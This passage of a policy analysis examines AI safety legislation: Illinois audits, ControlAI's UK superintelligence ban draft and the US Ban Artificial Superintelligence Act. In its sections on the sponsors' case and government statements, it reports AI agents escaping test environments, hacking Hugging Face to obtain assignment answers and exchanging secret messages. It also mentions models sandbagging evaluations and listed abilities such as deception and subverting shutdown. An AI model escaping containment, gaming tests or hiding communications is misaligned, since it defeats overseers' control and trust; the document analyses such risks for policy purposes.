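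The Illinois audits address only some of these criticisms. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents them as a move from disclosure to independent verification. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But the audit measures compliance with the law, and the law lets the company choose its own precautions, so a developer with lax standards could receive a perfect report.

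Much of the disagreement depends on the size of the disaster. If a model contributes to an attack that kills 60 people, incident reports can help officials and other developers prevent the next one. Incident reports can't help after extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from them. Disclosure could still help if a published assessment alarmed people enough to act before the release, but companies may publish their assessments on the day they release the model. The case for a power to block releases is much stronger for the worst outcomes.

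Opponents of such a power worry about who would hold it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a political tool. It would rather build on the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily allowed the government to run since 2024. The action against Anthropic makes this fear more credible, but it also shows that officials may block a model even without a procedure from Congress. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treats the episode as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system of regulation. A statute with published tests, deadlines and appeals would not remove the danger of political abuse, but it would give courts a standard for reviewing the government's decisions.

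There is still little evidence about how the disclosure laws work in practice. California's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027, and the first Illinois audits will not begin until 2028.

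## British AI bills and the proposed ban on superintelligence

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the American state laws on frontier AI developers. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill to create them. Members of Parliament outside the government have proposed their own laws. The most drastic is Alex Sobel's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which ministers have refused to support.

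### The missing government bill

In February 2026 Lord Leong told the House of Lords, on the government's behalf, that ministers would "legislate where necessary" but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). That July, a minister answering a question about AI legislation pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The bill's stated purpose is to make regulation support economic growth, which is very different from imposing legal duties on a few powerful developers.

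For now, existing regulators supervise most AI systems at the point of use. This can work well for a faulty medical tool, because a medical regulator knows what to look for. It works less well for catastrophic risks, because the best time to intervene may have passed by the time somebody uses a dangerous model.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and find gaps in their powers, but it set no special duties for the most powerful models. UK Parliament records a first reading on 4 March 2025 and no later stage. Private members' bills cannot carry over into a new session, so this one lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026. Lord Holmes still wants a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill", as he wrote in a February briefing (Holmes (2026),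 in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*).

Sobel and ControlAI first proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order British data centres to shut down, as a last resort, in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The Commons did not add it to the bill, and in July 2026 Sobel urged the Lords to take it up in the autumn. Peers were still examining the bill in detail that September, but there is no sign that they have adopted the amendment.

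A shutdown power could help if an AI system attacked critical infrastructure from a British data centre, the kind of emergency it was written for. It would be useless against a system running abroad, or one that had already copied itself elsewhere. Sobel accepted that the power had limits. In the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he argued that nobody could control a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods, so Britain had to prevent its creation.

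### Two versions of the title, one published text

Sobel introduced the ban under the Ten Minute Rule on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had written the draft with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published the proposed text the day before Sobel spoke (MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026).

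Parliament does not appear to have printed the bill's text, and it does not have to before second reading. The bill's official title omits the word "Security" from the name ControlAI uses. The stated purpose is the same in both, to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The details of individual clauses below come from a draft that ControlAI posted earlier in 2026, and any text Parliament prints could differ.

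### Precursors

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by its ability to overcome the British state. If the law applied only to systems that already had this ability, the police might act too late, so the draft also restricts three kinds of precursor.

| Precursor | What the Home Secretary must include | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Resource: a measurable input essential to developing superintelligence | Computing capacity designed mainly for AI | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what known purpose |
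| Skill: an ability that suggests superintelligence is getting closer | Cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons | Developers take prescribed precautions against material improvements |
| Accelerant: a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may intentionally pursue it |

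The rules on computing resemble those on money laundering. A supplier must report a customer it suspects of using its computers for an offence, even if the Home Secretary has not designated that supplier for regular monitoring. Such reports could reveal a secret project, because training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power. The rule would work less well against a company that owned its data centre and had no outside supplier to report it.

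An AI system has a precursor skill only if it can exercise the skill "independently", that is, without meaningful human direction. A program that helps a skilled hacker write code would not have such a skill, but one that plans and carries out an attack after a person names the target probably would. The prescribed precautions must include filtering dangerous material out of training data and avoiding training that rewards precursor skills. Developers must also watch for other abilities that could carry over to these skills, as programming does to hacking.

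ControlAI treats automated AI research more severely, because AI systems that design their own successors might improve faster than people could follow. The ban covers work that aims to let AI carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it sets or influences the goals, designs or methods without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage. An engineer who designs an experiment and asks a model to write the code would do nothing illegal, but a company that lets a team of AI agents choose, run and interpret experiments for a week, then train a new model on the results, would probably commit an offence.

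This would affect work that is already under way. The AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by an MP, Byrne (2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it would have to change its methods there or move the work. But the test only requires a person to approve each stage, not to understand it, so a company might comply by having an engineer click "approve" on proposals that no human could properly check.

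The precursor rules would not apply until the Home Secretary had made regulations specifying the resources, skills and accelerants. The draft requires these regulations but sets no deadline for them. A government that disliked the Act could therefore leave much of it inactive for some time, though a court could eventually order it to comply. The ban on developing superintelligence itself would start three months after the bill became law and does not depend on regulations.

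### Offences and penalties

Clause 7 creates two development offences. The first is intentionally doing work designed to develop superintelligence or make its development easier. The second is doing work with reckless disregard for the risk that it will have either result. Clause 9 prohibits deploying or operating a superintelligent system.

The intentional offence covers much more than deliberate attempts to build a superintelligence. Work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop a superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A security company might commit the offence by training a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software so that its clients could repair them. This is a serious drawback, because defenders need to know what an attacker's AI could do.

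Under clause 8, a person is reckless if there is a substantial risk that their work could develop superintelligence or help to do so, and they either fail to consider this risk properly or go ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not. Under clause 8(2), the court must presume a substantial risk if the work has materially improved a precursor skill. If the developer also broke the prescribed precautions in a way connected to that risk, recklessness is proved unless there is evidence to the contrary.

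An individual convicted of any of these offences can go to prison for life. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each further day. For a company with annual turnover of £20 billion, the main fine could reach £2 billion, and each further day could add about £2.7 million. The court must also confiscate the models, data and equipment involved and order their destruction, except for anything needed as evidence. The same penalties apply to automated AI research.

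These fines are large enough to change a company's plans, unlike the $1 million that California can impose for a first violation. But a drafting mistake would weaken enforcement. The penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to clause 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review an assessment, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offence. Parliament could easily correct this.

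Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft has no exemption for defence or national security, and its prohibitions bind the Crown. British intelligence officers could break the law by training an AI to conduct cyberattacks, and so could the AI Security Institute if it trained a model to hack to learn how dangerous such models might become. The lack of an exemption is consistent with ControlAI's view that nobody can control a superintelligence, not even the government that builds it. Ministers would probably demand an exemption for research before accepting anything similar.

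### A model that becomes better at hacking

Suppose Parliament has passed the draft and the Home Secretary has made the regulations. A company in London trains a general-purpose model to be better at programming. In tests, the new model breaks into a protected network by itself in 60% of attempts, compared with 20% for the old one.

An expert would almost certainly call this a material improvement in a precursor skill. Whether the company had committed the intentional offence would depend on what it was trying to do. It could argue that it had designed the training to improve programming, and that better hacking was a side effect. Prosecutors would look for hacking exercises in the training data, or for emails in which managers celebrated the result as a selling point. An exercise included to train the model to attack would be much stronger evidence than an email written afterwards.

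Clause 8(2) would help the prosecution prove recklessness by presuming a substantial risk. The draft does not specify how the company could rebut that presumption. British courts have sometimes read similar clauses as requiring a defendant only to raise evidence, which the prosecution must then disprove, because a stricter reading could conflict with the presumption of innocence. The company could argue that its model was still far from able to overcome the armed forces or the police. Even if that were true, the prosecution could reply that the risk need only be one of making superintelligence easier to develop.

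The prosecution would still have to prove that the company failed to consider the risk or acted unreasonably in going ahead. The company's best argument would be that it had followed every prescribed precaution, tested the model during training and stopped when the results became worrying. It could also argue that the improvement was unforeseeable, though this would be hard to believe if earlier models had become better at hacking whenever they became better at programming.

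A promise to release the model safely would help much less, because the court must disregard a developer's extra precautions if they are designed to manage the dangers of a superintelligence rather than to prevent its development. The court would probably have to disregard a filter that refuses hacking requests, since it keeps users from accessing the model's hacking skill without removing that skill.

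The presumption would apply very often. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, reported that tests by the AI Security Institute found the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or increased roughly fivefold each year (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). Almost every new leading model would therefore show a material improvement, and its developer's freedom would depend mainly on what a court considered reasonable. ControlAI may think this is right, because it wants companies to stop improving these skills. But a company deciding whether to train a model in Britain would struggle to know in advance what the law allowed.

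The Home Secretary would not have to wait for a trial:

- Under clause 25, inspectors could enter the company's premises without a warrant and test the model. They could forbid the company to watch or to keep the results, so that it could not train its next model to pass.
- Under clause 26, a suspension notice could stop the work if the Home Secretary reasonably believed that the company had broken the law, or was likely to, and that continuing could contribute to superintelligence.
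- Under clause 29, an emergency direction could stop the work for up to six months even if the company had obeyed every rule. It would be enough that the model's hacking skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary could renew the direction after giving Parliament reasons.

Officials in California, New York and Illinois have no comparable power over a dangerous model. The draft requires the Home Secretary to weigh whether an emergency direction is proportionate, but it creates no right of appeal, so a company would have to seek judicial review to challenge one. The draft also sets no limit on how long a suspension notice can last. A published test and an appeal to a specialist tribunal would make both powers harder to abuse.

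Clause 22 would also treat anyone who takes part in the work, including the company's staff, as having committed the company's offence, unless they show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who had seen the 60% result would struggle to show that they could not reasonably have known.

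ControlAI tries to soften this by requiring schemes to protect people who report accidents or other people's offences. Without them, a company might avoid testing for hacking at all, since a bad result could become evidence against it. But the Home Secretary would have six months to create the schemes, while the offences would take effect after three, so employees could be subject to the prohibition for several months before they had the promised protection.

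### Research done abroad

Clause 38 limits the offences to activities in the United Kingdom. An activity counts as taking place there if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organizational steps does. The law would probably still apply if the London company's engineers designed the training and rented computers in Texas to run it. It would not apply to work done entirely by a team in California, even if the team's company had a British parent.

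A foreign executive could also commit an offence by directing prohibited work in Britain. It is less clear whether a director in London would commit one by approving a project in California. The director might argue that one decision was not a substantial part of the project. That argument would be weaker for a management team that chose the objectives, allocated the money and could cancel the project.

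The company could then sell the Californian model in Britain, so the draft could stop British researchers from building a model that British customers could still use. Clause 9 forbids deploying a superintelligence, but a model that is much better only at hacking is not one. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction to a British operator, but enforcing one against the developer in California would be much harder.

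For this reason, the draft also requires the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. The government would have to hold a meeting of ministers at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament. It would also need plans for keeping the government and critical infrastructure running if somebody developed a superintelligence anyway, and would have to test those plans every six months.

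A court could probably enforce the meetings and reports, but it could not make other governments agree, and judges are reluctant to supervise diplomacy. Sobel acknowledged in his July article that the bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but he thought it would at least force the government to confront the threat.

### The letter and the government's refusal

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September asking him to back the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a global agreement. According to Stan, the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

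The government refused to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, saying that a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Without government support, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave further reasons at Labour's autumn conference. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

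The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the copyright owners can sue, but the developer probably commits no crime. A developer can also train abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image generator, after accepting there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

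Narayan's point about infrastructure is stronger in the short term. If nobody can build a superintelligence in Britain, a domestic ban removes little immediate danger. But the constraint could disappear as companies build more data centres, and the government wants Britain to develop advanced AI. A shortage of electricity is also no substitute for legal powers to inspect a laboratory or stop an experiment. Narayan's point also weakens the objection that the bill would harm the economy, since banning something that nobody in Britain can do should cost little. The costs would come mainly from the restrictions on precursors, which cover work that British laboratories can do now.

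Narayan set out the government's alternative in his written statement of 7 September. He described several incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments or reached systems they were not meant to, including one at the AI Security Institute. He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to AI agent incidents. It was also considering whether to strengthen its cybersecurity guidance.

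If Narayan is right about the cause, a security law could prevent similar incidents without banning any research. But the organizations had not used the available precautions well enough, which is also an argument for making them compulsory. Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had written to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

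### The human rights committee's alternative

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers chaired by Sobel, recommended a broad AI law in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee found that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. It also found that developers cooperate voluntarily with the AI Security Institute, which has no statutory powers.

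The committee wants a single independent regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. Low-risk systems would face few rules, while those with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before use. The law would ban some uses after a public consultation. The committee's examples include subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data, but they do not include superintelligence.

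This proposal is less drastic than Sobel's bill but would affect far more companies. It is more useful against harms that AI already causes, such as unfair automated decisions about individuals. Whether it helped prevent extinction would depend on whether the regulator treated a loss of control as a human rights risk and could examine models that companies used only internally. A regulator with expert staff and clear powers would still be a better starting point than the present system, in which nobody has legal authority to stop a release. Parliament could add the draft's emergency powers to such a law without adopting its presumption of recklessness or its life sentences.

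### The second reading and the debate since

The Commons had set Sobel's bill down for second reading on Friday 13 November, but it did not appear on that day's agenda. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 other private members' bills for that day and gives no reason for the omission. Sponsors often postpone their bills, and Parliament had apparently not yet printed the text of this one.

Even a place on such a long list would probably not have led to a debate. Sobel can choose another date before the session ends.

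On 19 November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open the Commons chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI. He planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Backbench debates like this one can put pressure on ministers but cannot change the law.

Burnham has since moved closer to the campaigners' view of the danger, but not of the bill. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that countries must unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. He also read out the AI Security Institute's warning that nobody knows how far AI companies can go in using AI to build better AI, or whether AI could eventually do so without human involvement. ControlAI's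 draft would make it a crime to pursue that goal in Britain, whereas Burnham's principle has no legal force unless governments put it into a treaty or statute.

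## The American bill to ban artificial superintelligence

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a broader ban than ControlAI's. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and any AI system with one of six "precursor" characteristics. It would also halt work on the most advanced models until a new federal department had written safety rules. The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

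Sanders, an independent from Vermont, is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar rely heavily on incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, more than 1,000 AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

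The sponsors also accuse the companies of failing to act on their promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their technology outgrew their safeguards. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

These are good reasons for binding rules, because each company now decides for itself whether it has reached the point at which it promised to stop. They support a permanent ban less strongly if existing security practices could have prevented the incidents, as Narayan argued about similar ones. Sanders answers that companies already losing control of their products should not be making them more powerful.

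Some people in the AI industry support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported it because superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Speaking personally, the Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current course. Support from a few employees does not establish how likely a catastrophe is, but it makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who do not understand the technology.

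### What the bill prohibits

The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than its sponsors' early summary did. The summary covered systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text introduced three weeks later covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

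This change may make little practical difference, because the ban on precursors covers much more. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, quotes the text. It defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and a company may not use such a system internally either. The characteristics include the capacity to:

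- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

In their September announcement, the sponsors also named subverting shutdown commands among the abilities that the bill would ban.

### The pause and the new department

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws on frontier developers. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

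There is no fixed end date, and a new department can take a long time to staff, so delays in government would keep companies waiting. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it could transfer people from 22 existing agencies, but few officials anywhere in government know how to evaluate an advanced AI model. Under ControlAI's British draft, delays would instead leave companies free to continue, because the precursor rules do not apply until the Home Secretary makes regulations.

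A president who disliked the pause could also end it quickly, by nominating a department head willing to write clear but undemanding rules. The bans on superintelligence and precursors would remain, because they do not depend on the department's rules.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of experts would advise the department on scientific and technical questions. The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

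Unlike Romney's 2024 bill, this would let officials see the plans for a system that a company meant to use internally and never sell.

However, it is unclear which models the department could approve. If nobody may possess a system with a precursor characteristic, a charter would be useful only for advanced models that have none of the six. A company would have to remove the prohibited abilities from a general-purpose model while keeping the rest, which could be hard because the ability to program, for example, also helps a model hack. Unless the department could grant exceptions, the temporary pause might become nearly permanent for the models that companies most want to build.

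Individuals who broke or tried to get around the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". This is a far stronger deterrent than a $1 million fine, but judges and prosecutors might hesitate to use it against a company with thousands of innocent employees and millions of customers.

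### Whether the bill would outlaw today's models

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release from 23 September, in which they said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors.

Anthropic figures cited in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* support the objection. The company reported that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A defendant could argue that a system "automates" research only if it does the whole job, in which case 26% would not be enough.

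A defendant would find it harder to argue that the words "greatly accelerate" do not apply. In November the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, which implies that AI raised the pace by more than 50%. A jury could reasonably call that a great acceleration, though a defendant could reply that progress on well-specified tasks exaggerates progress overall.

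Anthropic's safety policy has a similar threshold. The company promises to treat AI as "dramatically" accelerating progress when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. In a filing before a planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

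The other precursors may be even broader. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie and a poker program can bluff, so both arguably have the capacity to deceive humans. A court could avoid the absurd result of banning the poker program by requiring that a listed ability also "could lead to" superintelligence in the system concerned, but that reading would not exempt a leading general-purpose model.

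The objection is therefore largely correct, though the sponsors could reply, as ControlAI would, that a ban that didn't cover precursors might come too late. But legislators should understand that the bill would ban many of today's most capable models as well as a future technology. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true, since programs that read X-rays, for example, could continue, but it offers little reassurance to users of the most capable models.

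The ban on possession extends the effect beyond developers. Suppose a university laboratory has downloaded a model with public weights, and a new test shows that the model can break into protected networks by itself. The laboratory would then possess a prohibited system, even if it used the model only to translate documents. It could comply by deleting its copy, but it would first have to learn about the test.

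### Recklessness and an undefined term

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts usually define recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under that definition, someone at the university who had never heard of the test would not be reckless, but someone who read the results and kept using the model might be.

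Developers would face a greater risk of prosecution. Suppose the London company whose model became better at hacking were in Texas. Under the American bill, even its old model, which broke into a protected network in 20% of attempts, would probably be illegal, because it could already hack. If a court accepted that any listed ability is a precursor, prosecutors would not have to show that either model brought superintelligence closer. The managers would struggle to deny knowing of the risk, because they had the 20% result.

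A recklessness standard is nonetheless defensible. Developers rarely intend to create a dangerous ability, since many such abilities appear as side effects of training for something else. If prosecutors had to prove intent, a company could ignore every warning and escape punishment because it had not meant to create the ability. But combining recklessness with very broadly defined precursors could make ordinary research a crime. Congress could keep the standard and specify how well a system must perform before an ability counts as a precursor.

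Schlangen also complains that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. The term usually refers to AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The missing definition does little harm, because the first precursor covers the same danger in other words, along with much else. It would matter far more in a bill that banned only recursive self-improvement.

### Objections to a permanent American ban

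Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the AI industry, opposes the bill, although he wants an AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he calls a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks the proposal is naive about testing and focuses on hypothetical future risks at the expense of present ones.

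Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Under it, companies could keep building specialized tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more capable systems only after showing a competent independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control those systems. Marcus thinks this would encourage safety research by giving companies a high standard to meet, whereas only Congress could lift a permanent ban.

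He was writing on 3 September, before the sponsors released the full text. The charters and approvals in that text already resemble Aguirre's proposal for advanced systems, except those the precursor ban excludes. The disagreement over superintelligence itself is about who should be able to permit it. An agency could respond faster to a breakthrough in safety, but companies could lobby it in private, and a single official might make an irreversible mistake. Requiring an Act of Congress is slower and more public, which is an advantage if the decision could affect everyone.

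Marcus's point about testing is strong. To prove that a system beats people in "most domains or tasks", someone must decide what counts as a domain and how to weigh, say, chess against nursing. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the official tests.

The worry about acting alone is also serious. If the United States paused and China did not, Chinese developers might build a superintelligence first, and Americans would face the same danger with less influence over it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address foreign competition.

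The bill addresses foreign competition through diplomacy and export controls. The new department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to coordinate with its allies and use export controls to prevent anyone from developing it. These measures could take years, while the pause would start immediately. A country that is ahead can pause for about as long as its lead before others catch up, so a pause without an end date depends on reaching an agreement before then.

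Roll Call quotes a more sympathetic critic, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who credited the sponsors with "taking superintelligence seriously" but wanted a more measured approach. He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping.

A ban could also prevent large medical and economic benefits. Casar replied that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and much medical AI is specialized enough to remain legal. But a biology model that designs useful proteins might also help design a weapon, in which case the bill would prohibit it. The bill would also hold back general-purpose models that could speed up research in every field.

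By a rough calculation, the longer a ban lasted, the more it would have to reduce the chance of extinction to save lives overall. If a superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, a one-year delay would result in 6 million preventable deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives overall, in expectation, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. At the same rate, a century-long ban would result in 600 million preventable deaths, so it would have to reduce the chance by more than 7.5 percentage points.

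Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI would justify even the longer ban, but only if the ban removed at least three-quarters of that risk. Both thresholds become much lower if we count the future generations that extinction would prevent, and higher if we assume greater benefits from superintelligence. The calculation supports Marcus's distinction between a pause and a permanent ban, since a short pause can be justified without a high estimate of the risk.

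### The American and British bans compared

The British column describes ControlAI's draft.

| | American bill (S. 5493) | British draft (ControlAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A system that beats humans in most domains, could destroy or disempower humanity, or has any precursor characteristic | Developing a system that could overcome state authorities, or doing work that makes this easier |
| Mental element | Recklessness is enough | Intention or recklessness for developing superintelligence; a material improvement in a precursor skill creates a presumption of substantial risk |
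| Automated AI research | Nobody may have a system able to automate or greatly accelerate it | Nobody may intentionally pursue research by AI with "material autonomy" |
| Regulator | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which charters companies and approves releases | The Home Secretary, who can order inspections and stop work |
| Maximum penalty | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Life in prison; a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with additional daily fines |
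| Reach abroad | Export controls and coordination with allies | Covers work if a substantial part takes place in the UK |
| Treaty duty | The department must work with the State Department towards a ban | The Home Secretary must seek a ban, hold meetings twice a year and report annually |

On automated research, the American bill restricts what a system can do, while ControlAI's proposal restricts how people use it. A British company could keep a model capable of running its own experiments if an engineer approved each stage, but an American company could not keep the same model. The American rule is harder to evade by having someone click "approve", but it would also ban a useful assistant that could do AI research, even if its owner never asked it to.

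The American bill is also stricter about foreign models with precursor skills. ControlAI's draft would still let British customers buy them, whereas Sanders and Casar's ban on possession and deployment would apply to an American who downloaded a prohibited Chinese model. The ban would not stop the Chinese developer, because American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. However, the United States has more influence abroad than Britain because it can restrict exports of the advanced chips that developers need.

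### Prospects in the next Congress

The bill had little chance in 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Fortune noted that lawmakers had struggled to agree on much less sweeping AI rules. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027, when the sponsors can reintroduce the bill. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

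Trump is unlikely to sign this bill. At the UN General Assembly in September, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). To override a veto, supporters would need nearly every Democratic vote and many Republican ones.

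They could not count on every Democrat either. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives see the ban as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates. But other prominent Democrats have put forward their own plans. In late September, Representative Ro Khanna of California announced a broad AI bill that includes a temporary ban on "recursive AI", citing a risk of "civilizational extinction" (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026). Khanna has also called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a more modest aim than a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

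Casar has since suggested a narrower bill of his own. The day after METR published its estimate in November, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. That hope has some basis, since Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended the same September conference on AI as Sanders, and both men oppose new data centres. But Bannon is not a member of Congress, and Casar has not yet named any Republican legislators who would support the bill.

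A narrower bill would avoid the cost of a new department and the argument over whether a chatbot deceives people. It might also fit into the annual defence act, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act did in 2022. Trump would then have to veto the whole act to stop it, though Republicans could still insist on removing the provision first.

The bill's sponsors would have to define recursive self-improvement. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would stop researchers from using ordinary programming assistants, but if the ban covered only research with no human involvement, a company could keep one engineer in the process and continue almost as before. ControlAI's requirement that a person approve each material stage falls between these extremes. Congress could strengthen it by requiring that person to understand the proposal well enough to explain it.

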